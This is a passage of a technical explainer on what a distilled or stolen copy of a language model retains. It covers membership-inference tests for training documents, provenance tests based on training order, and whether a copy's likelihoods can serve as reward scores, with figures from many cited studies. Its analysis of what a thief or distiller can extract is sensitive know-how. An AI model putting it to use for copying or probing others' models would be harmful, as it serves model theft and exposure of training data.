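The algebra is correct, but assuming a perfectly fitted model removes most of the problem. Such a model gives zero probability to every text outside its training set, so a tester could tell whether a long text was in the set just by checking whether its likelihood is zero. The theorem also limits the advantage over guessing to √(KL(P_human‖P_model)/8), but that divergence is normally infinite for a perfectly fitted model, so the limit is uninformative.

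Real models give positive probability to texts they didn't train on, so P_model(x) is no longer a count, and the ratio can rank texts in the wrong order. Suppose a model's log-likelihoods are below those of the human distribution by 80 nats on legal contracts and by 200 on poems, and training on a document adds 5 nats. A contract the model didn't train on then has a log-ratio of −80, while a poem it did train on has −195. The useful denominator is the likelihood the same model would have given the text without training on it, which LiRA estimates. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train on their data only once, and that other scores may then do better than the ratio.

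They also compared how 15 scores ranked at membership inference and at detecting machine text. The membership test used five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and five kinds of text from MIMIR, a benchmark built from a public training collection called the Pile. The detection test used three open models and eight kinds of text. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order, and it was 0.78 for the ten scores that were strongest at membership inference. Binoculars, the two-model detector described earlier, had the best average on both tasks. Zlib ranked 10th in membership inference but 14th in detection. Machine text has a low loss and also compresses better than human text, so dividing the loss by the compressed size removes the difference.

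Koike and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't directly imply correlated rankings. A simpler explanation may be that both tasks reward scores that measure how predictable a text is. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) argue in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that the two kinds of method rely on very similar signals, and membership scores often classify machine-written text as training data. MIMIR may add to the overlap, because on some of its splits a classifier that only counts words has reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 without using the model, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench*. Part of Binoculars' lead may therefore come from differences between the two sets of texts that are unrelated to training.

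### How well the scores work on the original model

Early studies often reported good results because their members (texts in the training data) and non-members came from different periods. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues note that a word-counting classifier with no access to any model identified 94.7% of those members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used the Pile's own training and test data instead. For models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, most scores barely beat guessing.

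Wang and colleagues removed more of the remaining differences by using the order of the training data. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so the texts before and after any point in training come from the same distribution. A model saved at that point has trained on only the earlier texts. On five Pythia models, six scores, including loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and zlib, had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than 0.5.

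LiRA does only slightly better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each attack, the AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699 for targets that had trained once on a dataset suited to their size. Repeating data made the attack more accurate, and the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

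Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, most directly measured the effect of a single exposure to a document. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the same data in the same order, but inserted additional documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, choosing one document from each pair by coin flip. For comparison, they used the released model, which had trained on neither document in each pair.

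A single insertion raised the log-likelihood of documents new to the model by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. The table shows how well different scores separated these documents from their partners.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | 0.527 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.559 |
| Log-likelihood relative to the model before this stage | 0.603 |
| Relative to a model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
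| Relative to the exact twin | 0.767 |

Even with the twin, which no real tester would have, the test caught only 3.8% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8%. If one candidate document in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted test are false accusations. Short, formulaic StackExchange posts were easier, and with a threshold set for those posts alone, the test caught 52% of the members among them.

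A collection of documents is much easier to test than a single one, because the noise averages out. An 80% chance of detecting the collection at a 5% significance level requires 13 matched pairs with the exact twin, 14 with the model trained in a different order, and 87 with the model from before the training stage.

The effect also grew with repetition. For scientific papers from arXiv, it was almost proportional to the number of copies in the training data, and at eight copies the test caught 79% of the papers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. By this measure, a rise in log-likelihood from −640 to −600 is large for a short document. For a document of 200 tokens, the gain is 0.2 nats per token, compared with 0.16 for the arXiv papers after 8 exposures and 0.33 after 16.

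A tester also needs texts of the same kind that the model did not train on. Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they had not inserted into the training data still gained about 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. A paper's own insertion added less, 0.023. If a model predicts a novelist's book unusually well, the reason might be that it trained on many similar novels.

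Someone who steals the original's weights can run all of these tests as accurately as the developer, but still has to find or train a suitable reference model. Fine-tuning the stolen model does not necessarily destroy the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and its twin through the developer's full post-training process, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect remained.

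### What a distilled copy can lose

A document with a log-likelihood of −600 under the original model has a weight of about 10⁻²⁶¹ in the KL divergence. If a copy gives the document −640, the value for a model that never trained on it, the error of 40 nats adds about 10⁻²⁵⁹ nats to the KL divergence. The same error on a trillion such documents would add about 10⁻²⁴⁷. The copy could therefore retain no evidence of the original's training documents and still have a KL divergence too small to distinguish from zero. This is a more extreme case of the earlier one-in-a-million example.

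A real copy's error would probably be spread over the document's tokens, and the first few words of a document are common enough to appear in the original's output. But a 20-token opening at about −3 nats per token has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the original's output gives a copy trained on it no direct information about the rest of the document.

The student's own training data can cause the opposite error. Most developers who distil a model start from another model already trained on web text. If that text included the novel, the student may give it a high likelihood even though the original never trained on it, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly blame the original's developer.

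As in detection, the copy's errors hide the signal only when they vary between documents. The table adds such errors to Banaei and colleagues' results with the exact twin. The assumptions are that the copy keeps the full gain of 0.0221 nats per token, that its errors are unrelated to membership, and that all the variation is roughly bell-shaped.

| Standard deviation of the copy's error between documents, nats per token | AUROC for single documents | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
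|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 13 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | about 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | about 76 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | about 265 |

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) distilled students from three families of models. On web text outside the training data, the students' average loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats per token higher than their teachers'. The variation between documents could be smaller or larger than these average gaps, but the gaps are all bigger than the effect of one exposure.

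### What experiments with students have found

The 10⁻²⁵⁹ calculation shows what a small KL divergence allows, but real students may retain more. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, students learned from a teacher's full probabilities on one set of examples, and the researchers tested whether the students revealed which examples were in the teacher's separate training set. The data were small photographs, two collections of tabular records and Wikipedia text. The membership test, LiRA, was less accurate on average for the students than for the teachers, but almost as accurate for many individual examples. Its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the photographs.

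Training on one example changes a model's answers to others. In one case, a model's predictions on ten other images were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether its teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and the model tended to confuse them with birds if the parrot was in the training data. A student that learns from such predictions therefore also learns something about the parrot.

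Jagielski and colleagues point out that someone who has copied a model through its API can use their attack to test the copy for the original's training data without querying the original again. But most of their models were small classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and reveal a probability for each one. Someone copying a language model by training on sampled text gets much less information from each answer.

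Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They trained teachers with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 5,500 instructions and answers, then distilled students using a separate 5,500. The loss alone identified the teachers' training data with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.97. On the students, the most successful scores had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. The signal partly survived distillation, but it was far stronger in these teachers than it is in a model after one pass through a large training set.

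Students trained to minimise forward KL divergence from the teacher revealed more about the teacher's training data than students trained to minimise reverse KL divergence. At low false-alarm rates, students trained on text the teacher generated revealed the most. Zhang and colleagues think this is because teachers sometimes repeat training documents in their answers, and the student then trains on those documents directly.

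Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, found that attacks had similar overall accuracy on teacher models and the student models distilled from them. The attacks recognised members (texts in the training data) better in students and non-members better in teachers, so a student may also produce more false alarms.

A teacher model's full probabilities can carry much more of what it has memorised than its answers alone. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained small models on addition modulo 113. They stopped one teacher after it had memorised its 3,830 training sums but before it had learned the rule. Student models then learned from the teacher's probabilities for some of these sums. At a temperature of 10, which makes the differences between unlikely answers easier to learn, a student given enough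 of these sums could answer all the remaining ones correctly, but still failed on sums the teacher had not memorised. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities showed little more than the chosen answer, and the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

Borkar and colleagues counted an example as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher had memorised 0.33% of a million web texts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised 0.17% after ordinary training on the same texts, and a distilled student of the same size memorised 0.07%. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorised and the ordinarily trained small model had not. A second student, trained on the teacher's continuations of the texts, memorised 50 of those examples.

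All these students trained on the same documents as the teacher, or on the teacher's continuations of them. To see how much that mattered, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 examples that the first student had memorised from the training data and repeated the distillation with the same teacher. The new student memorised only four examples, none of them among the 706. This suggests that a student memorises hardly any of the teacher's training text verbatim unless it trains on the documents themselves.

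But a model can give a document a noticeably higher likelihood without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily LiRA could identify it as part of the training set. In Zhang and colleagues' student models, membership inference worked best on creative writing and general questions, with AUROCs close to 0.9, while verbatim memorization was strongest for classification and for questions about a supplied passage. So Borkar and colleagues' results don't rule out a membership signal in the student model's likelihoods.

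None of these experiments matches the novelist's situation, in which the original model trained on the book perhaps once among trillions of tokens and the student learned from a chatbot's answers to unrelated questions. If the effect in such a student were a tenth of what Banaei and colleagues measured, with the same noise, testing a collection would require about 1,200 matched pairs instead of 13. A single book could not be tested this way unless the tester could treat its chapters as separate documents and find a suitable match for each.

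### Testing with generated text alone

Anyone who distils a model through a service already has access to the original's answers, and can look for signs of membership there. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) proposes a method called SaMIA. It gives the model the first half of a text, samples several continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they contain:

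overlap = matching word sequences / all word sequences in the real second half.

If the real second half of a text is "fell overnight and flooded the road" and a sample reads "fell overnight and froze the pipes", four of the six words match, for an overlap of 0.67. A high average overlap across samples indicates that the text was in the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) also uses matching word sequences in generated text.

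Sampling each token separately, as described earlier, can also reveal a difference in likelihood. Suppose every token in the 200-token document has the same probability, about 0.050 if the original trained on the document and 0.041 if not. A tester could sample the next token ten times at each position, making 2,000 draws. On average, about 100 draws would match the document for a member and 82 for a non-member, and chance would typically move the count by about 9. That is fairly good evidence if the tester knows what count to expect from a non-member. The likelihood shows the same difference without the random variation, but the tester still has to know how hard the document is to predict.

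In one direct comparison, a method based on generated text did better than likelihood scores. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) tests students trained for one epoch on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, to determine whether a particular piece of reasoning was in their training data. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the student further to reproduce the candidate text, and measures how close it gets. For DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it reached an AUROC of 0.970, which was 27.8 percentage points better than Min-K%++, the strongest of the scores based on loss. For Gemini's, it reached 0.869, a lead of 3.5 points. The method needs the student's weights, so it wouldn't work through a service that returns only text. It also detects only texts that the student trained on directly, which are much easier to find than its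 teacher's training data.

The choice of text to score can matter as much as the choice between scoring and sampling. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of distillation in which the student writes an answer and the teacher, which has access to private records, supplies next-token probabilities for it. Signs of which records the teacher had used were often absent from the student's loss on fixed reference answers but appeared at scattered tokens in the student's fresh answers. The test compares the student's log-probability for each token with the highest value from several reference models trained without the records, so it needs both samples and likelihoods from the student itself.

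In principle, a student can't contain more information about the teacher's training data than the answers it learned from. Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless had more success testing the student than analysing those answers directly. They suggest that training combines weak clues from many answers, which makes the clues easier to find. A copy could therefore be useful for membership inference even to someone who kept every answer the original gave.

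### Using the order of the training data

A developer can sometimes avoid having to find non-members. Models tend to give a higher likelihood to texts from later in training, because further training gradually overwrites earlier effects. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether someone else's model derives from the developer's. A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain.

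The test takes a sample of the developer's training texts and calculates the rank correlation between

log [probability under the suspect model / probability under a reference model]

and each text's position in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model's likelihoods can correlate with that order only by chance. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so strong a correlation, and it doesn't matter how difficult the texts are.

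The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can use as many texts as needed to detect them. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. They could still detect one model's early training order after it had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but this took 256 million tokens of text. The method can also show which dataset a model trained on. Its results strongly suggest that a widely used Pythia model trained on the full Pile rather than the deduplicated version named in its documentation.

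This version of the test doesn't require the suspect's exact likelihoods. When the suspect service returned only predicted tokens, one query per token gave a rough estimate of the probabilities, which was enough to produce low p-values.

The test is harder when the developer can't query the suspect model and has only text that it wrote. One version counts the eight-token sequences that the text shares with each part of the training data, and checks whether later parts share more. For text from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million.

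Another version uses likelihoods and needs far less text. The developer repeats the last phase of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With two retrained versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working after the original was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as its initial training used.

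A distilled copy would be a poor replacement for the original in this last test. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 1B models whose final stage of training used the same data in a different order. The difference between the models' log-likelihoods varied across documents by only about 0.0075 nats per token, so much larger errors in the copy would hide the difference that the test measures. A small KL divergence from the original limits the copy's typical error on the suspect text, because that text comes from the original or a close relative. But the divergence would have to be far smaller than the 0.03 to 0.10 nats per token between Borkar and colleagues' students and their teachers. Stolen weights would be accurate enough, but the thief would also need the training data and its order.

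Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that started from the original's weights, but not student models trained only on its answers, so it remains unknown whether traces of the training order survive distillation.

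## Can a copy's probabilities serve as a reward score?

A reward score is a number that rates how good an answer is. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several answers, to filter training data, and to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known way to get a reward score from likelihoods is to compare the likelihoods two models give the same answer. If one of those models is a copy, small errors in it can change which of two answers scores higher. But someone who wants good scores, and doesn't need them to match the original model's, has easier options.

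### Turning preferences into likelihoods

Reward scores usually come from a separate reward model. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers usually make one by fine-tuning a large language model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Training fits the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

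Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If A's reward is 0.3 higher, the model predicts that people prefer A 57% of the time.

The developer then tunes the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the tuned model and π_ref is the reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this tuning. The KL term keeps the tuned model from drifting too far, and β controls how strongly. The best possible tuned model has a simple form:

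π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The tuned model then favours the first answer by a factor of e², or 7.4, so the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

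r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when subtracting one answer's reward from another's. The first term is the implicit reward. In the example it is 0.057 for the first answer and −0.143 for the second. These values differ by 0.2, as the true rewards do, though neither value is itself the true reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a training method that uses this relation to skip the separate reward model. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs.

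The formula returns a number for any two models, even if nobody used DPO to train them. That number matches the developer's own reward only if tuning reached the optimum. In practice, developers stop earlier and train for several purposes at once, so even exact weights may give a different reward from the one used in training.

### What an error in the copy does to the ranking

Take two answers to the same prompt, with β = 0.1:

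| | Log-likelihood, tuned model | Log-likelihood, reference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −120 | −135 | 1.5 |
| Answer B | −118 | −130 | 1.2 |
| Answer A, scored by a copy of the tuned model | −124 | −135 | 1.1 |

The original model ranks A above B. The copy scores A four nats too low and B correctly, so it ranks B above A. The predicted share of people who prefer A falls from 57% to 48%.

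β scales all the rewards equally, so the holder doesn't need to know it to rank answers. As in detection, an error that is the same for both answers is also harmless. But suppose the copy's errors on different answers are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 4 nats. It will then reverse about 30% of the pairs that are as close as A and B.

On a 100-token answer, 4 nats is 0.04 nats per token, which is within the range of average gaps that Borkar and colleagues measured between students and teachers. A constant error per token also biases the reward by length. If the copy's log-probabilities are 0.04 nats too low per token, a 300-token answer loses 12 nats and a 100-token answer loses 4, and the 8-nat difference lowers the longer answer's reward by an extra 0.8.

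The answers to be scored often come from another model, such as one the holder is training. Many will be mediocre answers that the original's tuning made less probable. The copy's KL divergence from the original is an average over the original's own answers, so it is a poor measure of the copy's errors on another model's answers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly even if the tuned model almost never produces a correct one. Tuning only has to raise the probability of correct answers by a factor of e^(δ/β), where δ is the desired gap in reward.

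With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, that factor is about 20. Suppose the reference model gives all the correct answers to a hard problem a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰, and tuning raises it to 2 × 10⁻²⁹. The KL divergence between the two models on this problem is about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ nats. By that standard, the untuned reference model is an almost perfect copy of the tuned one, but using it in place of the tuned model would give every answer a reward of zero.

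Razin and colleagues also found in an experiment that a model can score answers well without being able to write them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not generate any valid routes, so anyone distilling it from its answers would never see a correct one.

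Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, give an error bound that fits the problem better than KL divergence. They assume a limit ε on the error in any token's log-probability, at any position. Applied to an original and its copy, their argument shows that the predicted share of people who prefer A changes by at most

β × H × ε / 2,

where H is the length of the answers. With β = 0.1, answers of 200 tokens and ε = 0.01, the change is at most 10 percentage points. No copying method that learns from text alone can promise such a limit for every token in the vocabulary.

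### Where to get the reference model

Calculating the implicit reward requires both the tuned model and the reference model. In the example, B is more probable under the tuned model, and A gets the higher reward only because the reference model gave it so little probability.

A service normally offers only the tuned model. A thief who takes that model's weights doesn't automatically get the version from before tuning, and someone who distils the service's answers learns nothing about that version. The developer's reward model, if there was one, is usually separate too.

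An open base model can substitute for the missing reference model, but any difference between their log-likelihoods directly changes the reward. If the open model gives A a log-likelihood of −131 instead of −135 and gives B the same log-likelihood as the true reference, A's reward falls to 1.1 and B ranks above A, even though the holder has the exact weights of the tuned model.

The substitute works best if the original is itself a tuned version of an open model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, show why the intermediate versions aren't needed. If a developer tunes π₀ into π₁ and then π₁ into π₂, the implicit rewards of the two rounds add up to

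β log [π₁/π₀] + β log [π₂/π₁] = β log [π₂/π₀],

so the first and last versions are enough. This treats every round as reward optimisation with the same β. Developers usually also train on example answers, which teaches the model the format and tone of a chat assistant, and the ratio rewards these too.

A copier who has distilled the original into an open base model could use that base model as the reference. The ratio of the student's probability to the base model's then shows how much more probable an answer became when the student learned to imitate the original. Used as a reward, this ratio favors answers that sound like the original, and it may or may not match the preferences behind the original's tuning.

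### How good the scores are with exact probabilities

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from an extra output layer trained to produce a score, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both types from three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, both types averaged about 77% accuracy. On five other datasets, implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and explicit ones 66.3%. The explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons, and the largest gap was 7 points.

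This modest difference in accuracy had a larger effect on training. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward to label new answers from Gemma-2B over two further rounds of DPO. They then measured how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. That share rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again in both ways on the same data, and tested them on reworded answers and on new subjects.

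| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worst when the meaning stayed similar but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends on the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position sum to one, so training that makes "yes" more probable can make "sure" less probable, even though both express agreement.

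In a simpler experiment, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing.

Razin and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points on unchanged chat data, but Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 when they trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Different training settings may explain part of this, since Lin and colleagues tuned them separately for each type and gave the implicit models two passes over the data instead of one. Both groups found that implicit rewards are less dependable on unfamiliar answers, though the third row of the table is an exception.

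Li and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a different score. They argue that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward. For a whole answer it equals

α log π(y|x) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where α is a fixed scale. It needs neither preference data nor a reference model, which would suit the holder of a copy. But it simply favours the more probable answer, so it would choose B in the earlier example, where the implicit reward chooses A.

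In this argument, the writers of the training text are experts whose choices reveal what is good. If they choose well, text they would probably write deserves a high reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also reward its own biases this way.

The score was tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs in four subjects. The table shows the average over easy, normal and hard pairs.

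| Score | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained reward model) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained reward model) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen asked whether an answer is good, yes or no | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen asked which of two answers is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
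| Qwen asked for a score from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |

The endogenous reward practically ties with the best trained model because of its results on chat, since it trails both trained models on maths and code. Li and colleagues also used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with the original version of that model computing the reward. The trained model's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

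These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the comparison is different. Lin and Razin and their colleagues trained both types of reward on the same data from the same starting model. For the benchmark, Li and colleagues compared an already tuned chat model, without further training, with other developers' reward models, which differ in size and training data.

They also gave more weight to early tokens. On RM-Bench, each token's weight is 0.93 times the previous one's, down to a minimum of 0.03. In a 300-token answer, the first 49 tokens have about two thirds of the total weight. The theory concerns the unweighted sum, so it doesn't explain why the weighted version should work.

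The weights create an unexpected problem for a copy. The endogenous reward for a single token is, with α = 1,

log p(token) + V(before the token) − V(after the token),

where V is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the vocabulary. In an unweighted sum, nearly all the V terms cancel. With unequal weights they don't, and V depends on the raw logits, which the probabilities don't determine. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes V by 5 and leaves every probability the same. A student could therefore match the original's probabilities exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still rank answers differently. Someone with the original's weights has the raw logits and avoids this.

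### Scoring a known correct answer

A developer who trains a model on questions with known answers can use a simpler likelihood. The model writes its reasoning, the software appends the correct answer, and the reward is the probability of that answer given the reasoning. Good reasoning makes the correct answer more probable. Because the reasoning is fixed, the developer doesn't have to sum probabilities over all the reasoning that could have led to the answer.

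*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that uses the probability of the whole answer as the reward. This is the chance that the model would produce exactly that answer after its reasoning. Someone who can only generate text from the model can therefore estimate the reward for a short answer by sampling.

Longer answers are a problem for this reward, because one improbable token can make the whole product tiny. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) average the token probabilities instead. In their example, a three-token answer gets probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products, 0.006 and 0.032, differ fivefold, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the answer gets without any reasoning, so that easy answers don't earn a reward by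 default.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 49.4 for VeriFree and 52.0 for training with a specially trained checking model. Averaging the probabilities rather than multiplying them was crucial. When Yu and colleagues used the product in their own method, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. VeriFree addresses this problem by leaving out questions whose answers are longer than seven tokens.

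The average probability is also less sensitive than the log-likelihood to some of a copy's errors. If a copy gives one token of a ten-token answer a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the log-likelihood changes by 2.3 nats and the average by less than 0.00001. A small KL divergence can hide errors on tokens the original rarely picks, and these errors have almost no effect on the average, though errors on common tokens still affect it.

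The scorer also doesn't have to resemble any particular model. Yu and colleagues had people mark answers written by another group's published model, eight for each of 50 general and 50 mathematical questions. A rule-based checker separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.95 on maths but only 0.61 on general questions, where it rejected many correct answers with unexpected wording. The trained checking model scored 0.92 on maths and 0.69 on general questions. The probability reward beat the trained checker on both sets, even with a scorer as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B. In training, the model scores its own reasoning, so a developer who uses this method doesn't need a copy of anyone else's model.

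*RLP* (2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary text. Its reward is

log [probability of the next token with reasoning / probability without reasoning].

If thinking first raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is 0.41 nats. This version of the reward uses logarithms, so errors on improbable tokens matter again, but one probability comes from the model in training and the other from a slowly updated version of it.

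### The implicit reward as a detector

Liu and colleagues use the implicit reward to detect machine-written text. Their score, IRM, is

log [probability under the instruction-tuned model / probability under the base model],

and a high value suggests a machine. It needs no prompt. The idea is that chatbots are trained to earn high rewards, so their text should score higher than human text, whichever company made them.

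With two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, IRM averaged 91.8 on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. The figure combines AUROC and F1 scores. Binoculars, which also uses two models, got 87.7 with the same pair, and the tuned model's log-likelihood alone got 77.5. With the Gemma-2-2B pair, IRM got 77.1, slightly behind Binoculars at 77.8. Performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of models, and a larger or newer pair wasn't reliably better.

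It helps if the detecting models resemble the source. The Llama pair had an AUROC of 0.994 on text from Llama-2-70B, compared with an average of 0.972 over the four sources. But small open models also detected text from closed models well, so a stolen model would add little. The method needs a matching base model, and Liu and colleagues leave combining models from different families to future work.

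The detector's results also cast doubt on whether the ratio measures quality. If it did, reward models should detect machine text too, but two that Liu and colleagues tested, both trained to rank answers, averaged only 49.1 and 38.1. The ratio may instead measure how much a text sounds like a chat assistant. That is useful for detection, but as a reward it could favour that style over a correct answer.

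### Asking for a verdict in words

The holder of a copy can also ask the model which of two answers is better. *RMGAP* (2026) distinguishes between having the model write out its judgment and using the probability of a particular token, such as "Yes", as the score.

Samples are enough for both, because the verdict is short and usually neither outcome is rare. If a model outputs "Yes" for 70 of 100 identical requests, the probability is about 0.7, with a typical error of 0.05. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models trained to use the probability of "Yes" shared the main advantages of the explicit ones, including their robustness to rewording.

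In Li and colleagues' table, the best verbal judgment got 64.6 and the endogenous reward 70.2, but the prompts for verbal judgments allowed only "YES", "NO" or a single number, without any reasoning. Rating answers from 1 to 10 did worse than guessing, probably because two answers often got the same number. Judges that can explain themselves do better. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports 79.2% on the same benchmark for a judge with 32 billion parameters that reasons step by step when it is uncertain. That model is over four times as large as Li and colleagues' and had special training, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap.

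More samples can also improve a verbal judgment. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles and a critique of each answer, then combines several such judgments by voting. This takes far more computation than calculating a likelihood. *LongRM* (2025) reports that judges of this kind often fail on long material.

Many holders of a copy would do better with a reward model that anyone can download. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists several strong ones, including a 70-billion-parameter model that scores 95.0 on RewardBench, a standard test. The copy is useful mainly to someone who wants the original's own preferences, for example to train a second model that refuses the same requests.

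Such a person can collect the original's verdicts directly while the service is available and train the student on them. They can also check the student on the answers that matter by sending the same pairs to both models and counting how often the models agree. If the models agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs, the agreement rate is 90%, give or take about one percentage point. A comparable check of the implicit reward would require likelihoods from both the original and its reference model.

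## Which measure of closeness suits which use?

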